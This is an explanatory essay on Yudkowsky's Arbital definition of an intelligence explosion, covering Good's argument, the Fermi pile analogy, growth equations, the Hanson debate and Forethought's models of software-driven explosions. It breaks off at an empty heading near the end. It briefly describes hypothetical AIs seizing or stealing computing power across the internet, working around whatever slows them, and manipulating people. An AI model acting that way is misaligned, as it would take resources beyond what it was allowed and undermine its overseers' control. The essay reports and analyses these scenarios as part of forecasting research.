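# The Arbital article on the intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement

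## What the article says and where it comes from

An intelligence explosion is what happens if an AI gets fast and consistent returns on improving its own thinking over an extended period. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the term that sense in *Intelligence explosion*, a two-sentence entry on Arbital. Arbital was a wiki, active from about 2015 to 2017, where Yudkowsky set out much of his account of AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that it would be a good idea to run. The idea that a machine might design better machines is much older. Yudkowsky's version focuses on returns, meaning how much better the AI gets at thinking for the work it puts into improving.

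### The definition and the three ways

Yudkowsky's first sentence defines an intelligence explosion as what happens when an AI gets "fast, consistent returns" on the work it puts into improving its own cognitive powers, "over an extended period". Speed, consistency and duration are separate conditions, and an AI could meet any two while failing the third. If it doubled its speed by rewriting its code, doubled it again a week later, and then found nothing more to fix, its returns would be fast and consistent but would not last long enough. An AI that improved by a steady few per cent a decade would fail only on speed. An AI would fail on consistency if the same effort occasionally produced big gains, with long stretches of little or no progress in between.

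The entry doesn't give a numerical threshold for "fast". Yudkowsky comes closest to defining one in its parent page, Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, where he discusses capability gains that are rapid relative to people's ability to react to them, learn about them and develop responses. By that standard, a process that took many months could still count as fast.

The definition also requires that the machine invest in itself. A company whose human engineers make each model better than the last gets returns too, perhaps very good ones, but on a strict reading Yudkowsky's definition doesn't cover them until AI is doing a real share of the improving.

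Yudkowsky names three ways this could happen. The most stereotypical, he writes, is that the AI becomes able to optimise its own cognitive software. The AI could also use its intelligence to get more hardware, either by seizing "all the computing power on the Internet" or by solving the protein folding problem and then building nanocomputers.

The last of these goes from protein folding to nanocomputers, which would be computers with parts on the scale of molecules. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and the folding problem is to work out the shape from the chain. The entry skips the steps between solving that problem and building nanocomputers, but Yudkowsky sketches them on the parent page. An AI that could predict how proteins fold might run the prediction in reverse to design new ones. Design could even be easier in one respect, since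 the AI could choose chains with strong, predictable folds and ignore the awkward ones found in nature. It would then have to be a good enough engineer to get from designed proteins to molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that works at the scale of atoms and molecules.

All three are examples, and the wording doesn't limit the list to them. An AI that earned money and used it to buy ordinary chips would seem to qualify too, if the returns were good enough.

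### Where the summary differs

The parent page also carries a one-line summary of the entry that doesn't quite match it. Arbital let its writers compose short summaries of their pages, which readers saw when they hovered over a link. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), written by the team behind LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Arbital's pages, explains the feature. The summary of this entry describes an AI in which every self-improvement of size x "triggers >x further self-improvement", and says this remains true for some time.

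The summary's condition is that a multiplier, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement triggers in the next round, stays above one. The full text has no such requirement. Suppose an AI gains ten points of ability every week for three years because a week of its work is always worth ten points. Its returns are fast, consistent and lasting, so it fits the full text. But it doesn't meet the summary's condition, because its earlier gains don't make the later ones larger.

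The multiplier can also be above one without the returns being fast. This would happen if ten points led to eleven, and eleven to about twelve, but each round took thirty years. The summary leaves out how long each round takes.

Seizing computers also fits awkwardly under "self-improvement". An AI that took over a million machines would have far more computing power, but its program might be unchanged, and in the narrow sense that isn't self-improvement. The article's summary mentions only self-improvement, but its text also counts seizing computers. A better name for all these processes is "cognitive reinvestment", a phrase Yudkowsky uses on the parent page. It means using thinking ability to gain more thinking ability, whether through better software, more computers or better computers.

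Yudkowsky probably intended the summary's version, at least for the multiplier. Elsewhere on the parent Arbital page, he makes "compounding returns" on cognitive reinvestment the condition for an intelligence explosion that might reach superintelligence on a short timescale. When returns compound, each round of improvement adds to the next, which doesn't happen for the AI that gains a flat ten points a week. So the entry's text seems to state the idea slightly loosely, while the summary states it more precisely but omits speed and hardware.

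### What the parent page adds

Yudkowsky's *Advanced agent properties* lists thresholds of ability that might make an AI "advanced", such as knowing that it is a computer with an off-switch, or understanding people well enough to manipulate them. He uses "advanced" informally to mean powerful enough that alignment becomes a practical concern and the AI could be decisive in large-scale events. The intelligence explosion is the last of the properties he measures against human ability.

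The word "might" in the qualifying condition matters because people often treat an intelligence explosion and superintelligence as one event. An explosion could stop before producing superintelligence, which could also arise without one. In the sibling entry *Superintelligent* (2016), Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a machine that is significantly better than all humans in every cognitive domain, or at least plays perfectly where perfect play is possible, as in noughts and crosses. He writes that anyone who supposes such a machine is probably supposing either that an intelligence explosion happened or that a long period of progress approached its limit. He adds that the machine would still have bounds, but that they need not be low, just as a supernova is extremely hot but not infinitely so.

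Yudkowsky also distinguishes self-improvement from general intelligence, the ability to learn a wide range of new domains, which humans have to a much greater degree than chimpanzees. Under some hypotheses, self-improvement probably requires basic general intelligence, but Yudkowsky says this is "not a known fact" and lists programming skill as one possible route to self-improvement. If he is right that the question is open, an explosion could in principle start in a system that was unremarkable at most other things.

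He cares about speed because a safety measure that works on a weaker AI may fail on a stronger one. Arbital called such a failure a context disaster, and several may happen at once if capability rises faster than people can study it. The parent page describes observable warning signs. An AI might improve greatly with more hardware while orders of magnitude more hardware is still available, or its human programmers might be rapidly making its algorithms more efficient. In the second case humans are making the improvements, so the worry about rapid gains extends beyond an intelligence explosion as defined.

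In the entry, Yudkowsky defines the possibility of an intelligence explosion but does not argue that one will happen. He gives no probability or date for it, and no reason to expect fast returns over slow ones. He may have meant to write more, since the parent page ends with a list marked as work in progress, on which "self-improvement" and "self-modification" are headings with nothing under them.

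### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's earlier work

The statistician I. J. Good made the original argument in his 1965 paper "Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine". LessWrong's old wiki page *Intelligence explosion* reproduces the key passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be able to produce machines more capable than itself. He thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left people far behind.

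Given Good's definition, the step to better machines is hard to fault, but he goes too far in saying that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Surpassing people at machine design is enough to produce one improved machine, or a few. An explosion requires each new machine to design a better one, without the next improvement becoming so hard to find that the process stops. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this repetition as implicit in Good's idea: one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. Good assumed this repetition, and Yudkowsky's definition makes it the condition for an explosion. Good also began with a machine that was already better than everyone at everything, whereas Yudkowsky's wording sets no starting level.

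Ord calls the process recursive self-improvement and credits the phrase to work by Yudkowsky from 2001. An AI improves itself or builds a better successor, and the improved system then does the same. People do something faintly similar when they study, since some of what they learn helps them learn more, but nobody has yet redesigned the human brain. Forethought's author uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost all of the work. That usage is much broader than the Arbital entry's, which explains some of the confusion about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

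Yudkowsky argued about the idea at length in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, in an exchange that MIRI later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden take-off in capability. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the closest ancestor of the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky named returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue in Good's thesis. He agreed there with the researcher Anders Sandberg that others had written return-on-investment formulas for sharp speed-ups in economic or technological growth, but that hardly anyone had treated Good's thesis itself formally. When he announced the report in *New report* (2013), he hoped economists would take up the problem, specifically the part about intelligence rather than technological acceleration in general. The entry's vocabulary of investment and returns makes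 most sense if the entry is read as a one-paragraph summary of that report.

### Arbital and the later life of the text

Arbital began as an attempt at a better Wikipedia. Each page would explain one concept, and the software would arrange the pages to suit what the reader already knew. Alexei Andreev, its programmer, recounted the project's history in *Arbital postmortem* (2018). Yudkowsky pitched him the idea around the summer of 2014, and Andreev turned it down after finding a "huge graveyard" of similar projects. He changed his mind in January 2015. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code, and they opened a private version to MIRI at the end of that year.

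AI safety was the main subject they wanted to explain, but they feared that a site made up mostly of Yudkowsky's writing on it would never be widely used. In 2016, with two more people on the team, they turned to mathematics. At its peak, the mathematics project had about a dozen regular writers and, by Andreev's rough recollection, 50 to 200 readers a day. Almost everyone wanted to read intuitive explanations rather than write them. The team then tried to build a place for online debate and ran into much the same problem. In early 2017 Andreev's colleagues left after a disagreement over direction. He worked on a blogging version alone, burned out, and began winding up the company. The software went to MIRI.

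The public copy of the intelligence explosion entry has no creation date, so the closest available estimate is 2015 to 2017. Its sibling page, *Superintelligent*, shows a last update of 9 June 2016. The site deteriorated after the company closed, and one reader made a plain copy, posted as *arbital scrape*, because the original had become "unusably slow". In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved Arbital's public pages to their forum. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* estimates that Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words of them.

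LessWrong already had a page called "Intelligence explosion", which has caused confusion about who wrote what. The edit log at Alignment Forum's *Intelligence explosion*, a sister site's view of the same page, shows that a LessWrong developer replaced the first paragraph with "Eliezer's one-paragraph Arbital version" on 19 February 2025. The rest is community text from LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, a collection that LessWrong's team began importing in September 2020.

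The deleted paragraph was closer to Good's account than to Yudkowsky's. It described an agent that studies the processes behind its own intelligence, improves on them and creates a successor that does the same, in a positive feedback loop, up to some limit far above the human level. The paragraph after it still refers to "the positive feedback", though Yudkowsky's replacement doesn't mention any. That surviving paragraph is about hard takeoff, a fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which its writers distinguish from a soft takeoff only by speed. Those sentences aren't from Yudkowsky's Arbital entry, though he has written about fast takeoffs.

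Further down, the page has the arguments and forecasts that the entry lacks. The wiki's contributors summarise a 2010 paper in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued that, unless something intervenes at any step, there will be AI, soon afterwards AI above the human level, and soon after that AI far above it. They also report that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon saw a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion within 100 years.

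The passage easiest to mistake for Yudkowsky's is the "hypothetical path" through nanotechnology in the current version of LessWrong's *Intelligence explosion*, because it uses the same elements as his second sentence. In it, an AI gains access to other computers over the internet, uses them to invent a molecular assembler, has the assembler turn a large section of bedrock into a supercomputer, and only then searches for better algorithms to run on it. Every step in the wiki contributors' version has to succeed, whereas Yudkowsky offered better software, seized computers and new hardware as alternatives, any one of which would be enough if the returns were fast and continued.

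## When improvement feeds on itself

Suppose an AI improves itself by some amount x, and the better version then finds a further improvement of size kx. The next version finds k²x, the one after that k³x, and so on. If the multiplier k is 0.9, each gain is a tenth smaller than the last, and the total approaches 10x but never reaches it. If k is 1.1, each gain is a tenth larger than the last, so the fiftieth is more than 100 times the size of the first, and the total by then is over 1,100x.

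The difference takes a while to show. After five rounds the first AI has gained about 4.1x and the second about 6.1x, which an observer with rough measurements might not find striking. An AI with a multiplier below one can also improve a great deal. At k = 0.99, the total levels off near 100x.

The gains also have to keep going back into the process. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with personal savings. Someone who buys a single bond has invested, but their later earnings don't increase what that bond pays. Buying a $100 bond every year isn't a strong feedback loop either, because the amount reinvested stays at $100 however rich the buyer gets. An AI that found one brilliant improvement to its own code would be like the owner of the single bond.

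### The nuclear comparison

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction in a 2008 book chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", and returned to the comparison in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". In such a reaction, a neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, and some of those split other atoms. The average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in the current one is called k.

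The physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. As Yudkowsky describes it, Fermi's team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time. Each time, the neutron level rose and then settled at a higher value, as expected while the multiplier k is below one. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the level kept climbing because k had reached 1.0006. Yudkowsky's *Cascades Cycles Insight* gives the same figure and notes that at 0.9994, only slightly lower, the reaction would have died away.

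The neutron count in Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes, and he shut the pile down after 28 minutes. With a multiplier of k = 1.0006 per generation, doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a generation must have lasted about a tenth of a second on average. That is very slow for a nuclear reaction. Most neutrons are prompt, meaning they leave the atom as soon as it splits, but about 0.6% come later, from the breakdown of the fragments. The pile depended on these delayed neutrons, because without them k was only 0.9946. Yudkowsky says that if the prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth would have been 1,200 times as fast with the same multiplier. A savings account paying 2% a year has a higher multiplier, 1.02, but takes 35 years to double.

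Yudkowsky says he doesn't intend the pile as an argument by analogy, and the comparison fails in places. An AI might look for a way around whatever was slowing it, whereas uranium doesn't push the control rod back out. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* likewise treats the two processes as different in nature. The arrangement of bricks and rods sets k in the pile, while the neutrons do the multiplying. In an AI, the ability that grows also finds the next improvement, so k could rise or fall from one round to the next. Fermi could also calculate his multiplier in advance because he understood neutrons, but nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

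### Three growth equations

If k can change as the AI improves, we can look directly at how the rate of improvement depends on ability. Let y be the AI's ability and y' the rate at which it grows. The table compares three possible rules, each starting from y = 2. The unit of time could be a month or a year.

| Growth rule | Time from 2 to 4 | Time from 4 to 8 | Time from 8 to 16 | Long-run growth |
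|---|---|---|---|---|
| y' = log y | 1.92 | 2.29 | 3.27 | Slightly faster than a straight line |
| y' = y | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Exponential |
| y' = y² | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | Infinite at time 0.5 |

The logarithmic rule represents a pessimistic view of self-improvement. On many problems in computer science, a steady gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and improving an AI might be such a problem. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky called this case an "intelligence fizzle" and wrote it as a sequence, log(w), log(w + log(w)) and so on, which settles almost immediately on a fixed number. When readers objected to the formula, he answered that y' = log y would fit the idea better, and that it gives much the same growth as a constant rate. An AI that followed this revised rule would keep improving, but its work on itself would barely speed up the improvement.

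A blog post from CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, uses the same calculation to dispute Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Its author thinks it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns, as chess does, but admits that nobody can be sure.

At the other extreme, if y' = y², each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote. Such an equation could fit a long stretch of growth before some limit intervened, so using it doesn't require believing in infinite intelligence.

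### Why the length of a round matters

All three equations treat improvement as continuous. Toby Ord's August 2026 analysis for Forethought starts from the fact that improvement happens in rounds, since an AI has to design, train or rewrite something before the next round can begin. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If every round takes equally long, a vertical asymptote is impossible, however large the gains, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

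With a constant multiplier above one and rounds of equal length, growth is exponential. Growth can be much faster than that without reaching infinity in finite time. For example, an AI that starts with an ability of 1 and adds the square of its current ability each round goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule, y' = y², reaches infinity at time 1.

Improvement reaches an asymptote only if the length of each round shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Forethought's paper takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they were improving. If the first doubling of computer speed took two years, the second would take one year and the third six months, and the whole infinite series would take four years. Rounds of one year, then half a year, a third and a quarter also get shorter,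 but too slowly, so their total length grows without limit. If the rounds shrink fast enough, the same fixed improvement in each one is enough to produce an asymptote.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the most advanced technology for printing chips might take decades, and improving pretraining, the main early stage of training a language model, takes months. Rewriting the software around a model might take seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

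Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching an asymptote. Even some continuous equations behave this way. In y' = y log y, the logarithm of y grows exponentially, so y grows doubly exponentially. Economists usually write y' = y to the power r, which leaves this case out because any r above one produces an asymptote. Forethought's author argues that once rounds of improvement take real time, this kind of growth becomes the normal case for anything faster than exponential. An AI whose ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be an example, if the pattern continued.

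He suggests that an explosion might therefore come in phases. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but much faster, until ability nears some ceiling and levels off. This pattern doesn't make the process safe, since even a tenfold speedup in research would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into a year.

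### Hard and soft takeoff

A hard takeoff doesn't need an asymptote either. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence lies ten doublings beyond roughly human-level AI. At one doubling a year, the rise takes a decade, which most people would call a soft takeoff. At one doubling a week, it takes ten weeks.

Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff combines a multiplier well above one with short rounds of improvement. He calls an AI with both "prompt supercritical", a term from nuclear physics. It improves its own code, or rents or steals existing computers, so it doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory, which would be something like the late neutrons in Fermi's pile. He notes that an investment returning 100-fold in a year is far worse than one returning 1.001-fold every hour, if the investor can keep reinvesting. The hourly returns compound to more than 6,300-fold over the year.

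He contrasts this with an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributes to Robin Hanson, though without Hanson's confirmation. In this scenario, k is only slightly above one, as it seems to be for the world economy, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. Growth speeds up as AI does more of the work, until the economy doubles somewhere between once a month and once a year. That might still be shockingly fast, but people would have some chance to react.

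Yudkowsky says that going from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence could take "months or years, or days or seconds". He is more confident that an AI left to itself would either get stuck or break through, with only a narrow range of AIs in between that improve slowly and steadily.

### The case for high returns

"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" quotes a condition that David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Among systems of a certain kind, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Suppose a system of intelligence 100 can design one of 110. If δ means points, the 110 system can design one of 120, each later gain is also 10, and k is exactly one. If δ means a percentage, the 110 system can design one of 121, which can design one of 133.1. The gains are then 10, 11 and 12.1, and k is 1.1. So the thesis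 can describe steady progress or an explosion, depending on what δ means.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI's self-improvement would be explosive. People have had agriculture, science and computers, he says, but they have never been able to use these advances to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent of all these things, so its growth should be much steeper than anything in human history. This follows only if improvements to intelligence don't become drastically harder to find, and he cites human evolution as evidence that they don't.

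About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each step up in intelligence took ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. However, these species are just names given to fossils, and nobody knows that the two steps were equally large. Yudkowsky more or less concedes that his argument here is not rigorous. He points to brain sizes, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which to him suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

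His argument from the brain's energy use is more careful. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, or extra neurons added little thinking, evolution should have saved the energy and shrunk the brain. Instead, brains grew over hominid history to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. So better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky stressed that this is evidence about how much larger brains helped survival and reproduction. It doesn't show how much intelligence a larger brain adds.

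Yudkowsky accepts that selection for intelligence almost certainly intensified as hominids came to compete more with their brains. Stronger selection could have kept progress steady even as each unit of selection pressure brought smaller gains, but the mathematics of mutation limits how much this can explain. A mutation with a 3% advantage has about a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and needs roughly 768 generations to do it. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to nearly 7,700 generations. If improvements to the brain had brought advantages that small, evolution would have almost stalled. One weakness of this argument, which Yudkowsky mentions, is that sexual selection can turn a tiny gain in intelligence into a large gain in offspring if everyone wants the cleverest mate.

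Yudkowsky also argues that if returns had fallen steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, the way many species have evolved comparable poisons, but none has. He thinks luck is an unlikely explanation too. Intelligent observers only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, so its evolution could have been very improbable. But on the analysis he cites, very improbable steps should be spread roughly evenly over a planet's history, and the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to contain one.

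All this counts heavily against the view that every step up in intelligence requires exponentially larger brains or exponentially more searching. It doesn't yield a value for k, and Yudkowsky says we can infer very little about quantities from the growth in brain size. Evolution itself didn't become more intelligent when hominids did, so the fossil record contains no example of the loop he is arguing for. He infers that if blind mutation made steady progress, a designer that keeps improving should make accelerating progress. That holds only if the difficulty doesn't rise sharply above the human level. He sees no reason why it should, and notes that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. That is good evidence of room for improvement, but weaker evidence that the improvements are easy to find.

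Language is probably a bigger gap. Much of the human lead over chimpanzees may come from the ability to pass on knowledge, a threshold that a species can cross only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed it, since AIs could copy themselves and transfer whole skills. He continues the dispute for several more rounds without settling it.

### What is a unit of improvement?

Chalmers's δ has the same problem as the x in Arbital's summary. Unlike length, intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether returns seem to rise or fall can depend on the scale.

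Forethought's paper uses chess ratings to show this. The Elo rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If a program starts level with its opponent and improves itself by 100 points, then 90, then 81, k is 0.9 on the rating scale and the process is fizzling out. But its odds of winning go from 1 to about 1.78, 2.99 and 4.76, and each gain in odds is about 1.5 times the last.

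Some facts hold on both scales. The rating gains can never add up to more than 1,000 points, so the odds can never exceed about 316 to 1, and the program has a ceiling on either measure. More generally, Ord shows that growth has a vertical asymptote on both measures or on neither, as long as each can grow without limit only if the other does too. Taking logarithms doesn't change whether there is an asymptote, but it can turn exponential growth into linear growth, so claims about "exponential" progress in intelligence mean little until someone names the measure.

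Some measures of a machine's ability can become infinite while others stay finite. If a machine stops making mistakes, for example, its average time between failures becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100%. Yudkowsky handles problems of definition by looking at what the system can do. If a machine can solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, he doesn't much mind what anyone calls its intelligence. That is a reasonable way to recognise an explosion afterwards, but it doesn't help much with measuring k beforehand.

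### Does science count as a self-improving system?

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that the world already has self-improving systems and that they don't explode. His main example is science, where discoveries and instruments help researchers make further discoveries, yet progress is roughly linear because bottlenecks grow along with the effort. Yudkowsky published a reply the same year.

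Yudkowsky had accepted much of this observation in 2013. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspected that in many fields exponentially growing effort produces about the same progress each year. He thought the causes were mostly social, with each new researcher lowering the average contribution, but he allowed that science may simply get harder.

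He did not accept that AI must therefore behave in the same way. Scientists' brains have stayed essentially the same throughout the history of science, so the loop has always left out the part that an AI could improve. Some human efforts have also made faster than linear progress. Intel spent exponentially more on each generation of processors, but their computing power doubled faster than the spending did.

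This seems a good answer to the claim that self-improving systems progress linearly as a rule, but it does less to address the bottlenecks. A cleverer AI might need fewer experiments, but it would still have to wait for their results and for new models to finish training. In Ord's terms, such delays set a minimum generation time, which would rule out a vertical asymptote. Growth could still be exponential and very fast if that minimum were a few hours. If it were a year, people would have time to respond even with a doubling every round.

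## An AI that improves its own software

In 2008 Yudkowsky mostly pictured an AI reading and rewriting its own source code. That wouldn't improve a present-day language model much, because the program that runs it is short and most of its ability lies in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Neither people nor AIs can yet understand those numbers well enough to make the model smarter by editing them. Instead, AI systems help build the next model by writing training code, producing data and running experiments. A company then trains that model, often over several months.

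Google DeepMind gave an early example in May 2025. Its AlphaEvolve system, which used the company's Gemini models to write and test programs, found a way to run one of the calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve had helped to improve the model it ran on, but a 1% reduction makes little difference unless many more follow.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson doubted that one AI could pull far ahead of everyone else by improving itself. In the 2008 debate he argued that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, which firms make and pick up from one another. A firm that relied only on its own improvements would have to outdo the rest of the economy combined. He also thought that an AI would need a vast store of knowledge more than a brilliant design, and that gathering this knowledge would be slow.

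One of his test cases was Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart wanted to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The tools were good and other people copied them, but his laboratory never got far ahead of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that this loop was too weak to be a fair test. A mouse saves a programmer some effort, but the programmer's brain still does the hard part, and Engelbart couldn't improve that. Yudkowsky also expected AI projects with different designs to have trouble swapping parts, so a leading project might keep its gains to itself.

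Yudkowsky and Hanson each got something right. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a single general idea that helped almost everywhere, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on design. But Google's researchers published it in 2017 and the whole field adopted it, as Hanson would have expected. Knowledge also seems to matter a great deal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests that most software progress might come from better data.

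Hanson's argument is mainly about whether one firm could get far ahead of the others. Even if none could, AI software as a whole might still improve explosively, with many firms sharing the gains. Whether it would depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

### A model with the chips held fixed

Economists have a standard model for this. Let A be how much useful work AI software gets out of a given stock of chips, and let L be the research effort. The growth rate of A is proportional to L^λ · A^(−β).

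The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. It may well be below one, because people duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by about 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 29% if the researchers stay the same.

If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress then accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β exceeds one. The ratio r, called the returns to software research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

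Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the tipping point with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. There are then two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half. Later doublings are shorter still, and the infinite series takes eight months in total.

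The next table applies the general model to software that initially takes six months to double, roughly the pace Forethought estimated for AI in early 2025.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 3 years | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 15% longer | 3.7-fold | 24-fold | None |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | The same | 4-fold | 64-fold | None |
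| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 4.2-fold | 170-fold | After about 7.5 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 29% shorter | 5.8-fold | Already past the asymptote | After about 20 months |

An explosion in the formal sense can therefore be slow. With r at 1.2, software after a year is 4.2 times as efficient as at the start, compared with 4 times under plain exponential growth. Nobody measures software progress precisely enough to tell these apart. The pace also depends on λ. If r is still 1.2 but λ is 1, the asymptote comes after about 4.6 years instead of 7.5.

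A fizzle can also be fast. Forethought expects that AI able to do all the research would first cause a one-off jump in the pace of progress, because a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. The doubling time for software efficiency might drop to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the beginning, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

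### Estimates of r

No one can measure r for AI researchers before they exist, so people estimate it from human research. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, and assume that the returns won't change when AI takes over the research.

Forethought relies most on image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in that field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how much data game-playing AIs need to learn from, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. For algorithms in general, Forethought divides a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by about 7% annual growth in the number of programmers. This gives an r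 of about 4, though Forethought is very suspicious of that figure.

Most of these numbers are above one, but they are quite uncertain. The image-recognition figures concern the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running one. Forethought then adjusts r upwards, perhaps doubling it for improvements that build on better training, such as fine-tuning, and perhaps doubling it again because software also gains new abilities. Its best guess is then an r of 1 to 4. The direction of these adjustments is reasonable, but nobody has measured their size. Epoch AI also warns that estimates of software progress rest on doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of them could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

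### Experiments need chips too

Researchers had more computing power for testing ideas almost every year in the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress attributed to the researchers may have come from the added chips. For a world in which the stock of chips stops growing, Forethought lowers its best guess to between 0.5 and 2, which includes values above and below the tipping point.

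A simple formula shows why the cut is so large. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to the product of labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If labour and compute grew at the same rate in the past, and compute then stops growing, r falls to 0.55 of its old value. It would drop from 2 to 1.1, or from Epoch AI's 1.4 to 0.77. If compute grew faster than labour, which is likely, the fall is bigger.

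But better software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. If it can train the same model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments of that size, which eases the bottleneck. This only works if small experiments are informative enough. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from test models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Epoch AI notes, however, that some design changes help mainly at large scale and would be easy to miss in small tests.

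In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well labour can replace compute in AI research. In their baseline version the two are substitutes, so many more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. A second version accounts for the fact that experiments near the frontier need more compute as the leading models grow. In that version labour and compute are complements, and without more chips, extra researchers soon add almost nothing. The conclusion therefore depends on whether research requires experiments on the scale of the best models, and ten years of data from four companies may be too little to decide that.

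The other main obstacle Forethought considers is training time, but companies could choose to shorten it. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still put ten times as much effective computing power into the model. Some improvements, such as better prompts or tools around the model, need no long training run. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a software-driven explosion without preventing it. That seems right if the delay is modest, but each time a company shortens its runs, it gives up some of the gain in ability.

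### AI researchers working alone

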